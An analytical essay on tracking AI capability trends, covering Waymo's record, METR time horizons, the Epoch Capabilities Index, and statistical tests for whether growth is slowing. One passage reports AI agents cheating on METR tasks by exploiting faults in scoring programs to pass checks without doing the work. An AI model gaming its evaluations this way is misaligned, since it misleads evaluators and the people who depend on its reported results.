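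Driverless cars took a long time to develop. In 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across a desert, and the best one covered 7 of about 140 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started its car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

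The delay came largely from the need for reliability. Americans have roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles they drive. A car that completed 99.999% of its miles without a crash would crash once every 100,000 miles, five times as often. It could still drive for weeks without a problem, so a successful demonstration is little evidence that a car is ready. METR compared different fields and also found slower progress in self-driving than in software.

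Waymo's safety record now looks good. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo employees worked on both studies, but the one with Swiss Re used the insurer's data on human drivers. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since average American drivers would cause only two or three in the roughly 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven.

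Waymo's cars have several kinds of help that a human driver doesn't need:

- **Sensors.** The current design combines 13 cameras with radar and four lidars, which measure distances with laser pulses.
- **Maps.** Waymo surveys its service areas in advance, so a car already knows the position of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights.
- **Remote staff.** Cars can ask a person for advice about a confusing situation while continuing to control the steering and brakes themselves. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars.

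There are over 40 cars for each member of staff, so people clearly aren't doing most of the driving. But staff still matter in rare cases. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many cars sent confirmation requests at once, the staff fell behind, and cars blocked junctions. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

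Scaling has helped with driving too. Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that errors in predicting traffic fell as a power law of compute, in models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving. Goldberg, however, attributes Waymo's success to combining learning with conventional engineering, in which developers can test and replace each part separately. Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps, and has the best driverless record so far. Tesla is trying to drive with only cameras and one large network. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. If a Tesla fleet matched Waymo's safety record over a similar distance, that would be strong evidence that lidar, detailed maps and conventional engineering are unnecessary.

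### Missing data, method or hardware

Teleoperation is one way to tell these explanations apart. If a person can do a task by remote control, using only the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough, and the policy lacks data or a better method. If skilled operators also fail, the sensors or grippers are probably inadequate.

Operators can make robots fold laundry and pack boxes, and the best policies now often match them, so by this test hardware isn't what stops robots from doing these tasks. In fine finger work, however, operators get little information about force and almost none about touch, and they can't control many fingers precisely. Recording more hours with the same equipment won't fix that, so Brooks's objection holds for this kind of work.

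For coarser work, the main shortage seems to be varied data, which more spending could relieve. If companies paid people $20 an hour to wear recording devices, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data (876 million hours) would cost about $17.5 billion, less than 2% of a year's investment in AI chips and data centres. Whether that would be enough data depends on the exponent of the scaling law and on how well data on human movement transfers to robots.

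The case for a missing method is weaker. Robot policies have kept improving as developers add data, and they have begun to transfer skills to new machines and learn from single demonstrations. They haven't shown the reliability that driverless cars took more than a decade to reach. If errors stopped falling while companies kept adding varied data on tasks that operators can do, that would point to a missing method.

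## How the straight lines are made

To notice that progress has stalled, researchers need a measure they can follow for years. For AI in general, people mostly cite METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen along fairly straight lines on the usual charts. However, METR's vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, while each step up Epoch AI's axis adds the same number of points.

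### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

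p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the time a human takes to do it, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so p is 50% when t equals h.

Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

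| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

A computer searches for the values of h and β that make these results most probable. With natural logarithms, they are h = 1 hour and β = 1. The odds of success are then h/t, so they halve whenever the task doubles in length.

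An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so this agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For GPT-5, METR originally estimated horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio between these horizons is 5.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

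A model with a two-hour horizon may have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates the length of every task by 50%, every horizon is 50% too long, but the slope of the trend line stays the same.

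The slope would be wrong if the error depended on the length of the task. For example, if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, their faster times would make those tasks look too short, and METR would underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different kind of unevenness in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, and most of that rise falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

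### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks that have no human times, so it has to estimate their difficulty from the models' scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Suppose α is 1 for an easy benchmark and a hard one, and three models have these scores:

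| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

Since σ(0) is 50% and σ(2) is 88%, X's ability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and Y's ability is 2 units higher. Y's ability also equals the difficulty of the hard benchmark, and Z's ability is 2 units above that. Z is therefore 4 units above X, even though they have no benchmark in common, and the formula predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

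Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch AI's software adjusts the abilities of about 200 models and the difficulties and slopes of about 50 benchmarks together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a model with 150 points is not 50% more capable than one with 100. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale, and it now has 150.

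### Where the two trends stand

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, it released version 1.1 of its estimates, which used more tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). A correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, or eightfold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in version 1.1 at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

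Lee lists METR's estimates as three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra reached 167 points in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

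METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

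### One trend, three shapes

Time horizons grow exponentially while the ECI grows linearly, but both can describe the same progress. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the recent estimates from METR's data.

Suppose a model's horizon doubles at every step, and that β is 1 as in the first example:

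| Step | 50% horizon | Points gained | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 hour | 15 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 hours | 25 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 hours | 30 | 89% |

Steady progress produces an exponential curve in METR's horizon, which is measured in hours, a straight line in Epoch AI's index points, and an S-curve in percentage scores. The first two differ because METR's formula contains log h, the logarithm of the horizon, where Epoch AI's contains the index C, so the index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon. Percentages can't keep growing exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises an exponential curve fitted to scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, because the curve would have passed 100% in April 2026.

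The choice of scale changes which advances look large. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose by 36 minutes and the index by 16.5 points. From o1 to GPT-5, the horizon rose by about 140 minutes, roughly four times as much, while the index rose by 7.7 points, about half as much.

Some critics conclude that capability has no natural scale for the vertical axis of a graph. Temperature has one, since one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If each extra minute of time horizon were the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

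The index avoids this result, but its units depend on the function σ. By the formula, raising a score from 50% to 88% takes as much extra ability as raising it from 88% to 98%. The scores don't establish this, because other S-shaped functions could fit them about as well while spacing the models differently. The scores are therefore much better evidence of which of two models is better than of how large the difference is.

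"AI is improving exponentially" seems to have no definite meaning until someone names the measure. Still, one reason to prefer a logarithmic scale for time is that people build large tasks out of smaller ones. If each task combines four from the difficulty level below, tasks at successive levels might take 10, 40 and 160 minutes. A model that mastered one more level each year would then quadruple its horizon annually.

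The trends are still useful despite the choice of scale. With enough freedom to stretch the axis, anyone can straighten a rising curve after seeing the data. But METR chose its scale in March 2025, and models released later, which could have fallen well below the line, kept up with it or exceeded it. This is evidence of regular progress on METR's tasks, even if nobody can say how much "capability" each doubling represents.

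### Different levels, similar slopes

Becker starts by assuming that AI is much better in some fields than in others but improves at a similar rate in all of them. He expects doubling times of three to seven months even for writing quality and research taste, though he doesn't think the assumption is literally true.

In 2025, his METR colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng tested it by estimating horizons on nine benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but they grew at a similar rate. If horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with shorter horizons trails the other by a fixed amount of time. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, visual computer use would be about two years behind.

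Driving didn't fit, because the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year. Kwa and Cheng estimated this horizon from how far the cars went between human interventions. At that rate, it grows 2.3-fold in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Becker's assumption looks reasonable for tasks on a computer, but driving, the only physical task in the comparison with a long record, is evidence against it.

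OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on the company's internal research work rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, as Becker would expect.

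The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October, because the curve became shallower. Agents completed many more long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones. These estimates are rough, since each curve is based on two figures and researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. Still, Naam, who adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts implied.

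### Work that the lines leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be checked automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Lee adds that people at work often have to decide what needs doing, and may disagree about whether someone did it well.

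The hours on METR's chart clearly don't carry over to ordinary work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons people infer from the ECI are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google, which is about nine minutes. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace most office workers. Software matters a great deal in itself, and agents have improved at OpenAI's real tasks too.

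Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors start each task without background knowledge, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

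Work that needs judgement is even harder to chart. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November assessment, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show performance at only one point in time, so it will take several generations of models to show whether judgement improves as fast as programming.

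Task length on METR's scale also differs from the total time a body of work takes. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Even a single 16-hour task requires far less lasting learning than six months in a job. The suite contains no physical work.

### Where METR's tasks run out

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model completes some tasks and fails others. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The best models now complete most of these tasks, so their estimated horizons depend on a few failures.

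Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and β is 1. A model that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at these tasks has odds of 9 to 1, which gives a horizon of 72 hours. With one more success, the odds are 19 to 1 and the horizon is 152 hours. METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes this worse, because an agent sometimes passes the automatic check without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR's reviewers look for such attempts, but they then have to decide how to count them. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about a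 year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but timing three professionals on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work. Some forecasters convert index scores into hours instead. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the relation between index points and hours still holds above 16 hours, which METR's original tasks can't confirm.

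## Testing whether a line has bent

Time horizons can't grow exponentially for ever. The usual model of growth that levels off is an S-curve, which starts out exponential, slows around a midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling. For most of its rise, an S-curve is hard to tell from a plain exponential.

### How long a bend stays hidden

Let K be the ceiling, and let k be the number of doublings the exponential has made since the midpoint, so that k is negative before it. Then

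S-curve = K / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ)

exponential = K × 2ᵏ

S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 / (1 + 2ᵏ)

With a ceiling of 32 hours and a doubling time of four months, the two curves compare as follows:

| Months from the midpoint | k | Exponential | S-curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | −4 | 2 hours | 1.9 hours | 0.94 |
| −8 | −2 | 8 hours | 6.4 hours | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 128 hours | 25.6 hours | 0.2 |
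| 12 | 3 | 256 hours | 28.4 hours | 0.11 |

The ratio also gives the S-curve's current growth rate as a share of its original rate. The growth rate has fallen by a fifth eight months before the midpoint and by half at the midpoint. At that rate, doubling would take eight months.

METR's measurement errors are large enough to hide much of this. The top of its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours. If the true trend is an S-curve and METR's estimate falls exactly on it, the exponential that the curve followed early on stays inside an interval that wide until 1 + 2ᵏ reaches 5.5, where k is the number of doubling times since the midpoint. That takes almost nine months with a doubling time of about four months, and 15 months with a doubling time of seven.

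The interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was a little narrower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and an upper limit of over 20 hours. METR attributed the high upper limit to limited data. With that interval, the exponential becomes implausible about seven months after the midpoint, when growth has already been at least a fifth slower for 15 months.

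Several models show the trend more clearly than one, partly because errors in the human times shift all their horizons alike. Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would, because their results tend to match. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that when one system attempted a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

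Nobody knows the true exponential in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from results. If they refit the line whenever a model comes out, a slowdown flattens the fitted line, which hides part of the bend.

### Two S-curves fitted to METR's data

METR fitted an S-curve in its original study and reported a midpoint far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data for the 15 models it had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve has its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing for months when they published in February 2026.

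They also fitted a two-part model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the quality of its trained chains of thought, which is zero for models without them. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. On this view, base ability was levelling off when reasoning was introduced, and reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted midpoints of the two curves are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

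Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error on the horizons in minutes. The square root gives a typical error:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

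These errors depend mostly on the last few models. A curve that gives GPT-4 eight minutes instead of four is off by a factor of two but has a squared error of only 16, while one that misses GPT-5's original 137 minutes by 20% has a squared error of about 750. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a factor of two counts the same at any length, so scoring on raw minutes puts that curve at a disadvantage. It favours the single S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose that curve's constants to minimise this error.

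The two-part model with exponentials turns into METR's curve when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well, but its error in the table is more than eight times as large. That gap comes from the fitting method, so the errors are weak evidence about which shape is right.

The same mismatch can make growth look explosive. In 2025, an online analysis of METR's data fitted a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, to raw horizons and an exponential to their logarithms. The hyperbola seemed to fit better. When a reader fitted both curves to raw horizons, the exponential had about half the error, and the analyst accepted the correction.

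All the errors in the table are also in-sample, meaning Ge and colleagues scored each curve on the same points they used to fit it. A curve with more constants can usually fit those points more closely, whether or not it predicts new ones better. The exponential has two constants, the single S-curve has three, and the two-part model has six.

Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly after each midpoint, and levels off after the last. The proof is sound, but it assumes that no new S-curve will be added, which is the point in dispute. On a logarithmic scale, such a product can only get less steep, whereas METR's trend became steeper after 2024. The two-part model can reproduce that acceleration only because its formula includes a "1 +" that the proof leaves out.

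They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including the in-sample scoring, the unequal comparison and the untested assumption that abilities multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

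### How the two curves have fared

Newer models rule out the single S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the fitted curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Five days after the last model in the data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's later estimates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were more than two and a half times the ceiling. METR had revised its tasks in between, but the revision raised GPT-5's horizon by only about a third, far too little to explain the difference.

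The two-part model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's original line until about 3 July 2026, so no earlier result could have favoured one over the other. Both projections were too low. If horizons had doubled every seven months from the three hours that METR now estimates for GPT-5, they would have reached about seven hours in May 2026. METR added Mythos to its chart that month at more than twice that length.

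According to Fithian, the chart ended with Mythos. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended too heavily on how METR counted cheating to be conclusive. The measure Ge and colleagues used to build their model therefore stopped giving usable results just before the model's prediction began to differ from other predictions.

Other measures are evidence against the two-part model. If both base ability and reasoning had passed their midpoints by June 2026, progress should have slowed markedly since. The best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, slightly above the longer trend of 14, though that average could hide a slowdown in the last three months. The Anthropic models that METR examined were improving faster than before, and three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. But they come from only one company,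 and the two-part model was about the whole frontier.

### Scoring curves on unseen data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, uses a stricter test. It compares eight curves by how well each one predicts results that came after the data used to fit it. Three of the curves consist of straight lines:

- a single line
- one line for reasoning models and a separate one for the rest
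- a line that may change slope once, at a date the software picks

The other five steepen with time, at rates that range from a slight logarithmic curve to a hyperbola.

For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024. Epoch AI then added one model at a time, refitting each curve and predicting later scores at every step. Before looking at the results, it chose the error in predicting the next six months of scores as its main measure of accuracy. It did the same for the logarithm of METR's horizon, for an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and for an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data sets.

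Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. They showed a jump when reasoning models arrived, then growth two to three times as fast. On each measure, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. The main conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, one of which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

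On WeirdML V2, a single line made the best predictions. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such constraints. If so, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of tasks companies train for. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

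The WeirdML result may also reflect low statistical power, meaning the test had little chance of detecting a change of a given size. The data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared. A slope estimated from so short a period is uncertain, so even a large change might not stand out.

Two features of the design limit what it can show about a slowdown. Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, so it constrained six of the eight curves to grow at a constant or rising rate. Those six can't flatten, so only the curves with two lines could have shown a downward bend. The people who chose the curves had also seen the later data, although the software fitted each curve without it. In early 2024, few forecasters would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, which did not yet exist.

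Ge et al. and Epoch AI agree that reasoning models began a new phase of progress, but Ge et al. model that phase as an S-curve and Epoch AI models it as a straight line. Data up to early 2026 were not enough to tell which was right.

### A step or a steeper line

The trend may have bent upwards again in 2026, but it is hard to know where to put the break. The newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, in which growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast, if the break is placed at the release of Opus 4.5. Anthropic also calculated the trend with breaks at other models. Researchers who look for the most impressive break after seeing the data are more likely to find one by chance than if they had picked the break beforehand.

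Even when the date of the break is known, a one-off jump looks much like a lasting change in slope at first. Suppose one trend jumps by 10 points and then continues rising by 15.5 points a year, while another starts rising by 28.8 points a year without a jump. After one year, they have gained 25.5 and 28.8 points, which are hard to tell apart. After two years, they have gained 41 and 57.6 points.

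Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that it was too early to say whether AI progress had accelerated. Mythos was a single data point, and its jump could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might be unable to sustain. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still defend the view that progress jumped once at Mythos and was otherwise unchanged. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

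Those models are part of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, which is reasonable evidence of a change. But it covers only statistical error, and METR's overall plausible range is wider, from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look like acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

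### Setting up a fair test

Most of these disputes arise because people chose the curve, the scale or the dates after seeing the results. A forecaster can avoid that by publishing the following in advance:

1. **The measure.** This includes the success rate, the set of tasks and how to count cheating. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon roughly doubled, while the 80% horizon only went from 25 to 27 minutes. Either one could have supported a confident headline.
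2. **The curves.** Each needs fixed constants, so that it gives a definite prediction for any date. "Growth will slow eventually" can't fail.
3. **The scale.** Logarithms suit time horizons better than raw hours, because otherwise the latest model outweighs all the others.
4. **The window.** The forecaster specifies which models will count and when the test ends.

If the measure has to change during the test, researchers should run the old models on the new tasks. Otherwise, a trend that combines old and new estimates could bend just because the tasks changed. When METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly, it says, because some were no longer available.

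Fithian and Nguyen's work suggests avoiding the argument over scales by scoring predictions of success on individual tasks. They use measures such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose one curve predicts that the next model will have a horizon of 12 hours and another predicts 6. Under METR's formula with β equal to 1, the model's chance of succeeding on a six-hour task is 67% according to the first curve and 50% according to the second. If the model succeeds, the first curve scores 0.11 and the second 0.25. If it fails, they score 0.44 and 0.25. The forecaster adds up each curve's scores over many tasks and models.

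Fithian and Nguyen tested their curves on groups of tasks that they had left out of the fit. Curves that let difficulty rise unevenly with task length beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty may also rise unevenly among longer tasks. If it rises unusually fast over some range of lengths, the horizon would seem to stall there even if the models kept improving at the same rate. They address this by plotting the chance of success at several fixed task lengths as well as the horizon.

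The last thing to publish is how large a slowdown the test could detect. Suppose the forecaster fixes a line with a doubling time of four months, which is three doublings a year, and a leading model comes out every two months. If growth slows by d doublings a year, a model released t years later will fall short of the line by d × t doublings. If individual models scatter around the trend by s doublings, the smallest slowdown that the test would probably catch is

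d = 2.8 × s / √(sum of t² over all new models)

The factor 2.8 allows for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real slowdown. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a scatter of about one doubling. Half a doubling would be plausible for models well within the range of the tasks. The table shows how long the doubling time would have to become before the test would probably notice:

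| New models | Scatter of half a doubling | Scatter of one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in six months | 16 months | Even a complete stop could escape notice |
| 6 in a year | 5.7 months | 9.7 months |
| 12 in two years | 4.5 months | 5.1 months |

These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumptions that the old line is known exactly and the errors are independent. Even under these assumptions, if the growth rate had halved in June 2026, raising the doubling time to eight months, the test would probably have missed the change at the end of the year with either amount of scatter. With errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, it would probably still miss it in June 2027. A finding of no sign of a slowdown after a few months is therefore weak, as is a claim of a slowdown based on two or three disappointing models.

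Waiting longer helps only if the measure still works by then. Two more years at the old rate would take the horizon from 16 hours to about 1,000, or half a working year, and nobody has a set of tasks that take that long. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes Becker as "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". Epoch AI can extend the ECI by adding harder benchmarks, which makes it the better candidate for a test that has to run for years, provided that Epoch AI doesn't choose them with the trend in mind.

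## How long trends in other technologies have lasted

As of autumn 2026, nobody could tell from the results alone whether the growth of AI capabilities would soon slow, so people on both sides of the debate pointed to how trends in other technologies had ended.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves). He agrees, but the slogan doesn't specify when. He writes that the best way to work that out is to understand what drives the trend. For people who distrust every model of AI progress, he recommends expecting a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

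### The seven-year calculation

Alexander dates the present trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. With nothing else known, the median forecast is seven more years, and the chance that the trend ends within two is

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 1 − 7/9 = 22%

This assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years, so more than seven ninths of its life has already passed. The chance that a random moment falls that late is two in nine.

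In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves recounts how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott gave the Wall, then eight years old, an even chance of standing another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

A trend's age can be evidence that it will last. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this is true even if trends don't become sturdier as they age, as long as some are sturdier than others and nobody knows which. For example, if half of all new trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance, a new trend has a 27.5% chance of ending in its first year. After seven years, nearly all the fragile trends have ended, so a surviving trend has only a 5.5% chance of ending in the next year.

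How long the deep learning trend has lasted depends heavily on the starting date. Deep learning took off in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024.

| Trend dated from | Age in May 2026 | Median time left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 14 years | 12.5% |
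| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024 | 20 months | 20 months | 55% |

The last row best fits Alexander's own wording. He says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived. But 55%, like his 22%, is the chance of any change in the trend, whether a slowdown or another acceleration.

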